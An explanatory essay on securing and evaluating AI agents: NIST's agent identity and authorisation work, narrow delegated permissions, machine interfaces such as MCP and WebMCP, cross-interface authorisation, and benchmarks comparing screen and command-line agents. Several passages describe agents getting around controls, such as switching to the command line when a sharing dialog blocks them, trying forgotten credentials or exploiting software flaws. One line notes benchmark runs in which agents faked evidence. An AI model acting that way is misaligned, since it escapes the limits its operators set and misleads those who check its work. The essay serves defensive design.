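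The National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), a part of NIST that builds example security systems from commercial products, is planning a project on AI agents. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, February 2026) describes the plan. The project would aim to show how existing standards can be used to identify agents, authorise them, link them to the users they act for, log their actions and track where their data came from. The example systems would cover agents that a company runs itself, for office work, security or software development, and would leave outside agents from untrusted sources to a later stage.

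The paper consists largely of questions, including whether an agent's identity should be fixed or change with each task. In its response, *Comments on Concept Paper* (2026), the digital identity software company SpruceID recommends a lasting identity with permissions that expire after each task or session. This makes sense, because a firm can then review everything one agent has done without giving it permanent permissions.

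NIST received more than 600 formal responses, according to the conference session listing *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). The centre has since released a summary of them. According to the August post, which also draws on the comments, companies and identity vendors agree that agents should be "first-class entities" with their own identifiers, credentials and permissions, tied to the identity of the user or system that operates them.

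A separate NIST request for information, on agent security in general, drew similar answers. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) lists Okta, Cloudflare and the OpenID Foundation among those who supported verifiable credentials for each agent, limited authorisation and revocation at machine speed. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, two industry coalitions asked for limited, enforceable delegation that doesn't expose the user's own credentials. This agreement should carry somewhat less weight because Okta sells identity management and would benefit if every agent needed an identity. But the six security agencies, which have nothing to sell, recommend much the same.

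NIST has not yet turned this agreement into a working example. It finalised general guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse in September 2026 (NIST, 2026), and in October it published a post on agent identity, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). The conference listing for 10 November still called the NCCoE's demonstration "planned". The project's page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (the centre now writes "SI", for super intelligence, instead of "AI"), gives its status as "Soliciting Comments", with no fixed deadline. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) reports that at the recent San Francisco meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops OAuth, several groups were also discussing how to identify agents.

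A firm that wants narrow, delegated permissions today can therefore get most of the parts, but it has to put them together itself.

### Can anyone write the permissions in advance?

Booth and colleagues ask how to establish least privilege for an agent when its "required actions might not be fully predictable". This is probably the most serious objection to the approach. Suppose Dana's agent reads the purchase order and sees that the supplier delivered only part of the goods. To find out what the firm owes, it needs the delivery notes, which are in the warehouse system. The agent can't access that system because nobody foresaw the need when writing its permissions, whereas Dana would solve the problem with one phone call.

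NIST sees unpredictability as a reason for tighter limits. An agent with broad access may reach its goal by an unexpected route and delete a whole dataset on the way. Tighter limits make this less likely, but they can also prevent the agent from finishing a task, such as paying an invoice. A more practical approach is to let the agent start with permission to read a few records and request a further credential when it needs one. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners similarly recommend that organisations gradually give an agent more access and autonomy as they learn how it behaves.

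Narrow permissions suit routine work much better than open-ended work, and many people want agents for open-ended work. A firm that has paid thousands of invoices knows what paying one involves, so it can write the list once and reuse it. But if Dana asks the agent to find out why costs rose last year, almost any record might be relevant, so the task column excludes very little and the firm has to rely on the other two columns.

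Tight permissions also rely on the agent having no other way in. NIST warns that an agent with strictly limited authorisation may still gain more access by exploiting a software flaw or finding a forgotten login. Removing old credentials was always good practice, but it is more urgent when an agent may try them.

### Exceptions, and the temptation to allow everything

Even a well-understood task runs into small surprises. Say the supplier adds a $60 delivery charge, which brings the bill to $4,260. The agent is only allowed to pay $4,200, so the payment fails. If the agent asks Dana each time something like this happens, she will soon get a lot of requests, and NIST warns that people who get too many start clicking "allow" without thinking.

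A firm can avoid many of these interruptions by leaving some slack in the agent's permissions. The credential in the original invoice example allowed up to $5,000, which would have covered the delivery charge. The firm accepts the risk that a hijacked agent could overpay a known supplier by up to $800 so that Dana isn't interrupted over $60. It can also let a fixed rule handle small differences, or have the agent queue unusual invoices for her to review once a day. NIST mentions that AI companies are working on another option, a "flight plan" in which a person approves a set of actions together instead of one by one. None of these removes the trade-off, because an attacker can also use any slack in the permissions.

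Critics can also point out that people who find the restrictions annoying will get around them. NIST says that giving an agent one's own login, at home or at work, has quickly become common. Many developers run agents on their own computers under their own accounts, which gives the agents the same access the developers have. The company in the security agencies' procurement scenario granted broad access "to reduce friction" and checked the permissions only once. An agent may also ask for a password mid-task through a feature meant for clarifying questions, although the designers of the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, warn against using the feature for sensitive information.

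A firm can handle this reasonably well by having an administrator set the agent's permissions. If the administrator leaves out the payroll, the agent can't get it even if Dana approves every request she sees, because her approval can't add permissions. She could still give the agent her password, so the firm also has to make the approved route at least as convenient as sharing it.

At home, there is usually no administrator to set the agent's permissions. The user who decides what the agent may do is also the person who wants the task finished. The services the agent uses have little control over its identity and may not be able to tell it from the customer. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops sign-in standards, is looking at agent credentials that would be bound to a user's identity, but NIST describes this work as in its early phases. Typing in the password is usually the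 easiest option now, and NIST concludes that for consumers the "secure path" will also have to be the "easy path".

Consumers may also have a reason to dislike the secure path itself. Flanagan asks what identifying an agent means for the person behind it. A credential with two names on it is useful to Dana's employer, which already knows who she is. But someone who sends an agent to compare the prices of a medicine at six pharmacies may not want all six to have their name. For that, a service might need to know only that a real person authorised the agent, and a token that names the user reveals more.

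## The case for interfaces built for machines

Some researchers and companies want software to offer AI agents their own interface, alongside the one people see. They propose a set of named functions, each with typed inputs (a date must be a date, an amount must be a number), a stated meaning and a result that a program can read. One reason is that narrow permissions are easier to write for a function called "share one folder" than for a screen full of buttons. Another is that screens suit human eyes and hands, which agents don't have.

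### What a screen makes an agent work out

A file-sharing program stores each folder's ID, its owner and who may open it. It shows some of this on the screen, and an agent that uses the screen has to reconstruct from the image the data that the program already stores. The essay *What Is the Best Way for AI to Control a Computer?* calls this a "lossy round trip".

In *Build the web for agents, not agents for the web*, Lù, Kamath and colleagues (2025) found drawbacks in each of the alternatives to an interface built for agents. A screenshot omits hidden content, such as the options in a closed menu. The page's underlying code includes those options, but it can run to more than a million tokens (the chunks of text a model reads). At $2 per million tokens, reading such a page at each of 20 steps costs about $40. Existing web APIs use less text, but they usually offer fewer actions than the page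 does.

Lù and colleagues want AI researchers to help design websites for agents. Their proposed "Agentic Web Interface" would send agents a compact description of each page and offer the same high-level actions on every site. If too many agents arrived, they would wait in a queue so that the site didn't slow down for people. A person could pause the agent at any time and change its task. The paper deliberately includes no prototype, and nobody had yet tested its principles together.

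Wang and colleagues propose changing the basic unit of software from a feature on a page to an "invocable capability", a small function that an agent can run without a person. Screens would remain, mostly for supervision, debugging and unusual cases. They admit that nobody knows how small the functions should be. Large ones limit what an agent can do, and tiny ones leave it with too much to plan.

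Even specialists in screen-using agents expect something like this. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026) call these agents a "bridge technology" in *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents*, a survey of how developers train them. They think agents need screens for now, and cite an estimate that 60–80% of enterprise workflows are accessible only through graphical interfaces. This estimate is far higher than the 12% of functions Peng found to be screen-only, but it comes from a 2018 source, and Peng studied popular products with public APIs.

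In the long run, Hu and colleagues expect operating systems made for agents, with permissions and action logs built in. Until then, they ask for three standards: descriptions of on-screen controls that software can read, official ways to check whether a task succeeded, and common rules for sandboxes, including how to undo actions and how a person can step in.

### Sharing a folder without a screen

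Suppose Dana asks her agent to give the firm's outside auditor read access to a folder of invoices until the end of the month. On a screen, the agent would find the Share button, type the auditor's address, pick an access level from a menu and look for a message saying it had worked. With a well-designed machine interface, it could go like this:

1. The agent asks the file service what functions it offers. The list includes "share_folder", with a short description and the inputs it needs: a folder ID, an email address, an access level and an end date.
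2. The agent fills these in but gives the access level as "read", which the function doesn't accept. The service refuses and lists the levels it does accept, so the agent can correct this to "view".
3. The agent asks for a preview. The service changes nothing, but reports that the auditor would be able to open 214 files, including six in a subfolder called "Salary disputes". The agent asks Dana about these, and she tells it to leave them out.
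4. The agent sends the real request. The service checks that the agent's credential covers this folder and this recipient, then shares the files. If the connection drops, the agent can resend the request with the same reference number without creating a second share.
5. The service returns an ID for the share. The agent makes a separate call to read the folder's access list and confirms that the auditor can view the files but not edit them. It can use the ID later to remove the access.

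Researchers have asked for several of these features. *CLI-Anything* (2026), a project that builds command-line interfaces for existing programs, calls for error messages that explain how to recover and a way for agents to check what has changed before the next step. It also calls for automated checks of the finished file the user will open, because a program can report success and still produce a bad file. *A Decade in a Day* (2026) likewise gives agents separate commands for reading the state of their work.

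The preview helps Dana most, but it exists only if a developer has built it. The undo function can remove the auditor's access, but it can't retrieve files the auditor has already downloaded.

### The Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, standardises how agents find and call functions. A company runs an MCP server, a small program that offers these functions, called "tools", to agents. The agent's software sends a "tools/list" message to see the tools and a "tools/call" message to use one (Model Context Protocol specification, 2025). Each tool has a name, a definition of its inputs and, optionally, a definition of its output.

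A tool may also carry labels such as "read-only" or "destructive". A March 2026 post on the Model Context Protocol blog explains that an agent's software could approve a read-only tool automatically and ask the user before running a destructive one. But the server's operator writes the labels, so a malicious operator could label a deletion tool as read-only. The specification therefore says to distrust the labels unless they come from a trusted server.

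MCP is already in wide use. *From TCP/IP to MCP* (2026) reports tens of thousands of MCP servers and hundreds of thousands of tools. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) puts monthly downloads of the developer kits at more than 400 million, four times as many as at the start of the year, though one developer can account for many downloads. Anthropic donated the protocol in 2025 to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation.

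The protocol standardises the messages but lets each company define its own functions. In an example from Lù and colleagues, GitHub's tool for reading a file requires an owner and a repository, while GitLab's may require a project ID. They also object that MCP doesn't keep track of what the agent is looking at. An agent that has fetched a list of shoes in the right size may have to fetch the whole list again to sort it by price. The July 2026 version keeps even less track, because it made the protocol's core "stateless", which makes servers easier to run.

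MCP also does not determine what happens behind a tool. A tool may call an API, run a command or even click through a screen, so Dana's firm learns very little about a product's safety from the fact that it "supports MCP".

### WebMCP and Apple's objection

WebMCP, a proposal from Microsoft and Google, would put tools for AI agents in the web page itself. The Web Machine Learning Community Group's draft, *WebMCP*, lets a site's developer register JavaScript functions that an agent in the browser can call. A shop could offer "add to basket" as a function as well as a button. The agent would need the page open in a tab, according to The DropTimes' *Google Details WebMCP Origin Trial for Chrome 149 With DevTools Support*.

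WebMCP is still experimental. Google released an early preview in February 2026 and announced in May that sites could test it with real visitors from Chrome 149. The Chromium project's *Intent to Experiment* schedules the trial through version 156 and estimates a full release in 157. Microsoft's *WebMCP* page lists 17 November 2026 as the end date for a similar trial in Edge. The draft is not a standard of the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which oversees many web standards, but June minutes from W3C (2026) record a plan to move it to a formal working group.

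Browser makers disagree about WebMCP. W3C TAG's *Incubation* (2026), a record of the review by the consortium's architecture group, describes Mozilla as interested and WebKit, the team behind Safari's browser engine, as negative. Grigsby (2026), in *Improvements to Web for AI Should Benefit All Users*, quotes the Safari team's argument that if an agent can't tell what a page's controls do, the page is poorly labeled, and the developer should fix the labels in HTML and ARIA, the markup that screen readers also use. That would help blind users as well as agents. The team added, in a passage quoted in *Agents and closing gaps with existing semantics*, that agents would still choose WebMCP tools by reading ordinary-language descriptions, which may be ambiguous or false.

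According to Farolino, who works on the proposal, this preference for better markup was also the main reason some members of the architecture group resisted WebMCP in August. Others were happy with it, and the group had not taken a formal position.

Apple's argument is convincing where an agent only needs to find the right button, but even with better labels, Dana still wouldn't know that she was about to share six files about salary disputes. Somebody has to build a preview to show her that, either on the page or as a function.

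WebMCP also has security problems. *WebMCP-Phalanx* (2026) tested the design in a real browser and found structural flaws that allow several kinds of attack. It proposes that the browser track who owns each tool, so that a script on the page can't forge ownership.

### LUMOS

*LUMOS* (Thota, 2026) builds an agent interface from information that already exists for disabled users. Windows keeps a structured description of most controls on the screen, including their names, types and positions, for screen readers. LUMOS turns this description into a short list and gives each control an ID, so a text area in Notepad might become A2. The model chooses one action, such as typing a sentence into A2. LUMOS performs it in the visible window, then reads the controls again.

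LUMOS doesn't require developers to change their programs. It avoids hidden functions, so the agent can do only what a person could see and do, and it asks for confirmation before risky steps such as sending an email. But how well it works depends on how well developers have labelled their controls, and many programs, especially old ones, have poor labels.

Thota has built a prototype for Windows and describes it writing text in Notepad and searching for Outlook. The design is sensible, but nobody has yet measured its advantages. The paper proposes comparing it with agents that use screenshots but doesn't report any results.

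### Less than a screen allows, or more

People use "an interface for AI" to mean two different things. A constrained interface offers a few validated functions, fewer than a person has on screen. A privileged interface adds powers that no human user has, such as changing thousands of records at once, reading data that never appears on a screen, or accessing the operating system.

*From Computer-Use Agents to Agent-Use Computers* argues for constrained machine interfaces with the example of an agent that may draft emails but not send them. If the agent works through the screen, it can see the Send button, and the user has to trust it not to click. A machine interface can omit the send function. It can also hide private messages and notifications that would be visible on the screen. Lù and colleagues similarly suggest that an agent's interface might allow more than a site's existing API but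 less than its human users get.

*What Is the Best Way for AI to Control a Computer?* compares two ways to delete a file. A general command deletes whatever path the agent gives it. A narrower function deletes only preview images that belong to the current project, records each deletion and lets the user undo it. But the essay acknowledges that models may invent functions that don't exist, because they were trained on enormous amounts of command-line code but never on a new program's own functions.

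The same essay also shows how a constrained interface can become powerful. It recommends that agents write short programs that call the narrow functions, because making hundreds of calls one by one is slow. Such a program could enlarge all the small text in a document with little risk, but if the function shares folders, it could share 5,000 of them before Dana notices. The interface therefore needs to limit the number of actions as well as the kinds.

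Other proposals require special privileges from the start. *From Computer-Use Agents to Agent-Use Computers* proposes adding a "broker" to the operating system, a privileged program that would collect functions from every running app and offer them to agents in one place. The broker could enforce permissions and keep records across all the apps. It would also be a very attractive target, because an attacker who controlled it could reach every app.

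Agents can also gain privileges by accident. Lù and colleagues warn about the internal APIs that websites use to communicate with their own pages. An agent with a powerful key to such an API may skip the password prompt and two-factor check that a person would see on the screen. The developers may never have thought of those checks as part of the interface.

The promise of speed and reliability can support giving an agent either a general-purpose API or a constrained one, but the safety argument supports only the constrained one. For example, a company can't use the safety of an email function that only writes drafts to defend giving an agent a general-purpose API.

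Existing APIs often lack the safeguards that the constrained version needs. Peng scored the safety features of the 1,143 functions in the study that agents could at least partly call. Only 11.7% got the top score, meaning they had human confirmation, recovery procedures and an audit trail. Another 35.6% had limited credentials but no labels marking risky actions, and 7.3% had nothing beyond a basic login. Blender, a 3D graphics program, lets agents call nearly all its features but cannot limit an agent's credentials to some of them.

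### The owner writes the list

A machine interface contains only what the service's owner puts in it. Peng found that Notion's API concentrated on databases and left out features such as comments and permission settings. Peng thinks gaps like these mostly reflect what other programs needed in the past. But an owner could also leave out a function on purpose, such as cancelling a subscription or exporting data to a competitor. A person could still do these things through the graphical interface, while an agent confined to the API couldn't.

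Peng proposes a "parity principle", under which agents should be able to call every function that people can use on screen, with safety information attached. This would solve the problem of missing functions, but it conflicts with the constrained version, which deliberately leaves functions out. The draft-only email agent would get its send function back, and the user would have to rely on permissions to block sending.

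Defenders of machine interfaces reply that service owners have good reasons to offer useful ones. *From Computer-Use Agents to Agent-Use Computers* points out that a separate interface lets a service tell agents from people and set different limits for each. Services that shut agents out may also lose customers to those that don't. These incentives are weak for a company that profits from keeping customers on its pages.

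The screen also protects the user. *Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (2026) proposes a file in which site owners state how they would like agents to connect. Agents would use the ordinary page only where no better interface exists. Whether owners may also block agents from that page is a separate dispute. If they don't, an agent whose interface has no send function can still click Send on the page.

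### One folder, five routes

Suppose Dana's firm requires approval whenever someone uses the Share dialog to give an outsider access. The agent can also change the same access list from the command line, without opening the dialog. If the dialog blocks the request, the agent may try the command line instead, even without bad intentions.

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents*, study this problem across five routes: the screen, the command line, an API, scripts and MCP. Applying the same policy to every route helps, but they argue it isn't enough. An approval for the dialog might carry over to an API that gives the auditor editing rights by default. The folder's contents might change between the approval and the action. The agent might read a confidential file through one route and send it to an outsider through another, even though the policy would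 allow each step by itself.

Under their design, the company first lists every route to each protected action and checks that all the routes pass through a common checkpoint. Software translates each request into a standard description that records who wants to do what, to which resource and for whom. If the policy allows the request, the agent gets a ticket for one action by one route. The system checks everything again just before making the change, and an agent that switches routes loses its ticket and must apply for a new one.

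The system reports success only when it has a receipt from the place where the change happened. If the receipt goes missing, it reports the outcome as uncertain, because the agent might otherwise assume that a payment had failed and make it twice.

Zhu and Wang tested the rules on 12 kinds of action, such as deleting a document or cancelling a meeting. They used five routes for each, 60 in total, in 1,732 simulated scenarios.

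| Controls | Scenarios handled correctly |
|---|---|
| A guard on one interface | 33.3% |
| One policy shared by all interfaces | 83.1% |
| The full design | 100% |

The shared policy got 292 scenarios wrong. In 96 of these, the agent switched routes, in another 96 something changed after the approval, and in 100 a series of permitted steps together caused a leak.

Zhu and Wang wrote the scenarios and defined the right answers themselves, so the perfect score shows only that their software follows its own rules. They have not released the software for others to check. The percentages also depend on how many scenarios of each kind they included. The cases that the weaker controls missed are more informative, since a real firm could easily make the same mistakes.

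In practice, it is difficult to list every route, and the guarantee doesn't cover any that are left out. Zhu and Wang would exclude free-form shell commands unless the company replaces them with fixed operations, but many coding agents depend on those commands. If a firm adds a carefully limited machine interface and leaves the shell open, its agent gains a new route and keeps all the ones it already had.

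### A channel people don't use

Dana can spot a mistake in a sharing dialog at a glance, but she is unlikely to read a log of API calls. If agents move to interfaces that people never use, their mistakes may go unnoticed for longer.

Developers can make the work visible again in several ways. Lù and colleagues suggest software that translates between the machine interface and the ordinary page, so that the page shows each change as the agent makes it. MCP Apps, an extension to MCP, lets a tool return an interactive panel inside the conversation. In the folder example, such a panel could show Dana all 214 files before the agent shares them, whereas many sharing dialogs would show her less.

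Human review works much better when an agent has a constrained interface than when it has a privileged one. A reviewer can check one folder, but would have to rely on a summary or a sample to check 5,000. If the agent uses data that has never appeared on any screen, someone has to build a way for people to see it.

An agent can also miss things that a person would see. Hu and colleagues point out that screens carry coloured warnings and greyed-out buttons, which help a screen-using agent notice that something is wrong. An agent that calls a function gets no such warning unless a developer has included it in the function's reply.

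## How much ability human interfaces cost an AI

An agent confined to the screen can use only what the screen shows, and it has to click to reach it. If this made agents much worse at their work, few firms would accept a screen-only rule, even if it improved safety. In 2026 several research groups measured the loss by giving agents the same tasks through different interfaces. Their results range from no loss to near-total failure, largely because the groups chose different tasks and sets of commands.

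### History: fair games and bad clicking

AI developers have imposed human limits on their systems before, to make contests fair. In 2019, Google DeepMind's AlphaStar played the strategy game StarCraft II against people. A program can see far more of the map at once than a person can, and can issue commands faster than any person, so a win without limits might have shown only that computers are quick. DeepMind therefore made AlphaStar view the game through a movable camera, as players do, delayed its reactions, and capped its rate of actions.

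Nobody competes against the agent that pays Dana's invoices, so fairness isn't a reason to limit it. A human-like limit at work is worth the lost ability only if it brings some other benefit, such as making the agent safer or easier to watch.

AI agents used to lose much of their ability when they had to work through human interfaces. OSWorld, the best-known test of screen use, has 369 tasks on a real desktop, in programs such as LibreOffice, Chrome and the image editor GIMP. Zhu and Cai report that the best agent in the original study completed less than 12.2% of them, while people completed 72.4%. On WebArena, a set of tasks on realistic copies of websites, the best agent built on GPT-4 completed 14.41%, compared with 78.24% for people.

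Agents have since improved quickly. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) reproduces the official results for an updated version of OSWorld. Among models that used only the screen, the best score rose from 43.9% in July 2025 to 62.9% that October and 86.0% in August 2026. In *cua-speedrun*, Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026) then measured 90.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a representative subset of 50 tasks, with partial credit for unfinished work. Screen agents have passed the human figure, and on tasks like these another interface could add at most about nine points to Astra's score.

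OSWorld scores may overstate some agents' ability, though. *OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that could use only the screen on 1,000 new tasks in 33 desktop programs. GPT-5.4 completed 68.3%, compared with its published 75.0% on OSWorld. The small model EvoCUA-8B fell from 46.1% to 10.9%, perhaps because its developers had trained it on tasks too similar to OSWorld's.

None of these scores isolates the effect of the interface. The top entry on the whole leaderboard, at 90.2%, could write code as well as click, but it came from a different developer than the 86.0% model, so the 4.2-point difference might have nothing to do with the ability to write code. To measure how much ability an AI loses by working through a screen, researchers have to keep everything else as similar as they can.

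### One model, with and without a screen

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report such a comparison in an appendix to *WeaveBench*. They gave GPT-5.5 the OSWorld tasks twice, with the same instructions except for the description of its tools. In one run, it received screenshots and used a mouse and keyboard. In the other, it received no images and used shell commands and code, which could also control the browser.

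| OSWorld tasks | Success by command line | Success by screen | Steps by command line | Steps by screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image editing (GIMP) | 57.7% | 42.3% | 17.9 | 24.7 |
| Spreadsheets (LibreOffice Calc) | 91.5% | 89.4% | 9.8 | 30.3 |
| Documents (LibreOffice Writer) | 78.3% | 87.0% | 11.3 | 27.6 |
| Several programs at once | 79.2% | 83.7% | 16.4 | 42.3 |
| All tasks | 79.1% | 77.3% | 14.3 | 29.0 |

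The overall difference in success, 1.8 points, is too small to show which agent is better. The differences on individual programs are larger but are based on few tasks. The two Writer scores, for example, fit 18 and 20 successes out of 23. Still, an agent that couldn't see did surprisingly better at image editing than one that could. Many edits, such as resizing a picture or changing its brightness, are easy to express as commands.

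The difference in steps is much clearer. The command-line agent needed about half as many, because one command can change a whole file, while the screen agent clicks and then checks a new screenshot. The ratio is approximate because the two agents' steps aren't quite equivalent.

Li and colleagues had GPT-5.5 judge whether each agent had done what the user wanted, with access to the machine and the agent's record, and then reviewed the verdicts by hand. This replaced OSWorld's own checking programs, which sometimes look for the exact state that a person's clicks would leave behind. The change was fairer to agents that used the command line, but it makes the scores hard to compare with those on the leaderboard.

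There is also reason to expect a close result on OSWorld, because people designed the test for screens but it partly tests use of the command line. The research group Epoch AI found that about 15% of OSWorld's tasks require only a terminal, and that an agent can do another 30% by replacing much of the intended clicking with commands and Python scripts. It also judged about 10% of the tasks invalid because of serious errors. Parity on OSWorld therefore doesn't mean the two interfaces are equal everywhere.

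### A command line is only as good as its commands

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GUI vs. CLI*, got a very different result. They took tasks from OpenComputer, rewrote the instructions to describe an outcome instead of a series of clicks, and added other tasks for balance, for a total of 440 tasks in 18 programs. Both kinds of agent got the same goals and starting files, and the same software checked their results.

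The best screen agent, GPT-5.4, completed 59.1% of the tasks. The best command-line agent, which used the newer GPT-5.5, completed 48.2%. The screen agents' lead was much larger when both agents used the same model. GPT-5.4 completed only 24.3% by command line, and two Claude models also did about twice as well by screen.

The command line in this study was much narrower than the one Li and colleagues used. Agents could make changes only with the fixed set of commands that CLI-Anything supplied for each program. They couldn't write their own scripts or edit the files directly. If the set had no command for adding a comment to a spreadsheet cell, the agent couldn't add one, however well it understood the task.

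Zhou and colleagues found that the original commands could satisfy only 37.6% of the individual checks on the finished work. When they repaired the gaps, the command-line success rate rose from 48.2% to 69.3%, about ten percentage points above the best screen agent. But they used the checks to decide what to repair, and they present 69.3% as an upper bound. A firm that had to guess in advance which commands its agent would need would probably do worse.

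The failures also had different causes. Zhou and colleagues examined 80 failed runs by each of the two best agents and attributed 93.8% of the command-line failures to missing or badly described commands. The screen agent had a full set of functions but struggled to use them. In 61.3% of its failures it got the sequence of operations wrong, for example by skipping a confirmation, and in the rest it couldn't find the right control. Better models should help with both of the screen agent's problems, but not with missing commands.

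This also explains why the results varied so much by type of work. GPT-5.5 completed every game-development task by command line but only 35.3% of the web tasks and 9.8% of those in RenderDoc, a program for debugging graphics. GPT-5.4's results on the screen varied less, from 42.9% to 88.2%, probably because every program comes with a complete interface for people, whereas somebody had to build each set of commands.

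*A Decade in a Day* gives a sense of how much the commands matter. Using one model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, it compares several ways of operating eight desktop programs without a screen:

| Interface | Success on 368 tasks |
|---|---|
| Commands from CLI-Anything | 17.4% |
| The programs' own developer tools | 68.5% |
| Small commands built for agents | 72.3% |
| The same, plus larger commands that match users' goals | 74.5% |

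The best and worst of these differ by 57 points, far more than the 1.8 points between screen and command line on OSWorld. Nobody can therefore test the claim that agents do better by command line without specifying which command line.

Larger commands can save a lot of work. In one of the paper's examples, an agent had to colour a map of countries by GDP in equal bands. In an old release of QGIS, a mapping program, it had to construct eleven bands through a long chain of calls, and it failed after 33 turns. A newer release had a single operation that created the bands from a given width, and the same agent finished in 11 turns. QGIS's developers hadn't made that change for AI agents.

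The form of a command can affect an agent's performance even when two interfaces offer the same functions. *Matched Capabilities, Different Behaviors* (2026) compares a command line with the Model Context Protocol. On ALFWorld, a simulated household where the agent acts through text, the small model Qwen3-14B scored 56.7 by command line and 20.1 through the protocol. On WebShop, a simulated shopping site, the protocol scored higher, 64.4 to 59.5. Other models in the study showed similar reversals, so a firm can't assume that an interface suited to one agent or task will suit another.

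### Choosing the tasks can choose the winner

In *Beyond the GUI Paradigm*, Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents could operate an Android phone through its command line instead of its touchscreen. On AndroidWorld, an existing set of tasks designed for the touchscreen, Claude Opus 4.7 completed 71.8% by command line, while the best screen agent they could reproduce completed 69.3%. On MobileWorld, a harder set, the scores were 51.9% by command line and 43.2% by screen.

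Gu and colleagues then created 45 types of task to show what the command line does well. They included deleting every file of one kind, finding the three largest categories of spending, and checking whether anyone had sent a text during yesterday's meetings. Some involved settings that no single app displays, such as which apps have permission to see the phone's location. Command-line agents completed 60.7–68.9% of these tasks, while screen agents completed 22.2–33.3%. Command-line agents also averaged 10.7 steps, compared with 18.6 for screen agents.

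The researchers picked these tasks because they favour the command line, so the results help show where a screen-only rule would hurt performance but are a poor guide to how much ability an AI would lose on average. The command-line agents also ran on large general models such as Opus 4.7, while the screen agents used models with 8 billion or 32 billion parameters (a rough measure of a model's size), two of them specialised for phones. A larger model on the touchscreen might have closed part of the gap.

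Sometimes the screen works better than the command line. Gu and colleagues couldn't find a command-line solution for 13 of AndroidWorld's 116 tasks, even with human help. Some of these tasks involved drawing freehand, taking a photo or reading a receipt in a picture. On MobileWorld, a few tasks needed details that appeared only inside an app, such as the total in a shopping basket. A benchmark with enough tasks like these could favor the screen just as strongly as other benchmarks favor the command line.

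Aggarwal and Welleck (2026), in *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists*, came closer to isolating the effect of clicking. They built software that let an agent move around a 3D scene, follow directions from a guide, or mark objects in a scan or video. For each task, they compared how the same model did with a graphical interface and with an API that offered the same operations.

| Job | Score by API | Score by screen |
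|---|---|---|
| Finding a place from a description | 83.9 | 85.2 |
| Finding a place by asking a guide | 67.4 | 63.4 |
| Marking parts of a 3D scan | 26.7 | 28.1 |
| Marking objects in a video | 95.8 | 94.6 |

The two interfaces stayed within four points of each other, and each scored higher twice. This November result, the newest of the matched comparisons, suggests that current models lose little by having to point and click. But the jobs are very different from office work, and Aggarwal and Welleck designed the screens themselves. Dana's accounting program may have crowded menus that an agent can't navigate, or an API that leaves out half of what she can do in the program.

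Aggarwal and Welleck also cite ApprenticeBench, a 2026 benchmark from NeoCognition, for the stronger claim that the best agents now do at least as well through screens as through APIs. They give no figures from it. The claim fits their own results, but readers can't tell from it whether the benchmark's APIs covered everything the screens did. API coverage decided the outcome in the study by Zhou and colleagues.

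### Jobs that need both

Most of this evidence compares one interface with the other, but many people switch between them. A programmer might notice on a dashboard that a website is returning errors, edit a configuration file in a terminal, and then check the dashboard again. The main part of WeaveBench has 114 jobs of this kind. Li and colleagues included only jobs that required looking at or operating a screen as well as making changes with commands or code.

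They ran each model with the screen alone, the command line alone, and both:

| Interfaces allowed | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen only | 0.8% | 0.8% | 1.8% |
| Command line only | 2.6% | 2.6% | 3.5% |
| Both | 22.8% | 33.3% | 35.1% |

The low scores in the first two rows are unsurprising, since Li and colleagues had ruled out jobs that one interface could handle. The bottom row is more informative because it shows how hard combining them was for these models. The software around the model made a large difference too. Opus 4.7 reached 41.2%, the highest score, in Anthropic's Claude Code, but only 13.2% in OpenAI's Codex. (All of these scores exclude runs in which the agent faked part of its evidence.)

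On older tests that didn't require both interfaces, adding a second one helped much less. Li and colleagues cite gains of 3.2 points on OSWorld-MCP, which adds MCP tools to OSWorld, and 4.5 points on MCPWorld. The benefit for an ordinary office lies between those few points and WeaveBench's thirty-odd, depending on how much of its work requires both interfaces. Paying an invoice on screen requires only one, but correcting a spreadsheet export that the accounting program can't import might require both.

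A second interface can also make an agent worse. When *HybridCUA* (2026) added a command line to a small model that had been using only the screen, the model's accuracy dropped from 38.8% to 18.4%. It took fewer steps, but only because it failed sooner. After training with both interfaces, it reached 53.6%. *CUA-Universe* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also trained a small model to combine them. On OSWorld, that model gained 16.8 points over using the screen alone and took 57% fewer steps, although some of that gain may come from the additional training. The largest models already know the command line well from the code in their training data, so they are less likely to need this training.

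A screen-only rule would probably reduce a leading model's accuracy very little on ordinary single tasks. The loss was 1.8 points in the closest comparison on office software, which used GPT-5.5, an older model than GPT-6 Astra. When a program's commands are incomplete, a model is more accurate using the screen. The rule would seriously harm work that spans many records or several apps, depends on information no screen displays, or requires changes to files and code. A firm could learn more about its own losses by sorting a month of its tasks into these groups than by reading another leaderboard.

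### The cost in time

Time is a separate matter, because an agent can get the right answer slowly. Zhou and colleagues timed three models on both interfaces, and from their figures one can work out how much longer 1,000 tasks would take by screen:

| Model | Seconds per task by screen | Seconds per task by command line | Extra hours by screen per 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 455.8 | 254.4 | 56 |
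| Claude Opus 4.7 | 346.4 | 248.8 | 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 245.4 | 208.6 | 10 |

These averages include failed attempts, and the command-line agents failed far more often. GPT-5.4 spent 455.8 seconds per attempt by screen and succeeded 59.1% of the time, or about 771 seconds per success. By command line, it spent 254.4 seconds per attempt and succeeded 24.3% of the time, or about 1,047 seconds per success. At those rates, completing 1,000 tasks successfully would take roughly 214 hours by screen and 291 hours by command line with that incomplete set of commands.

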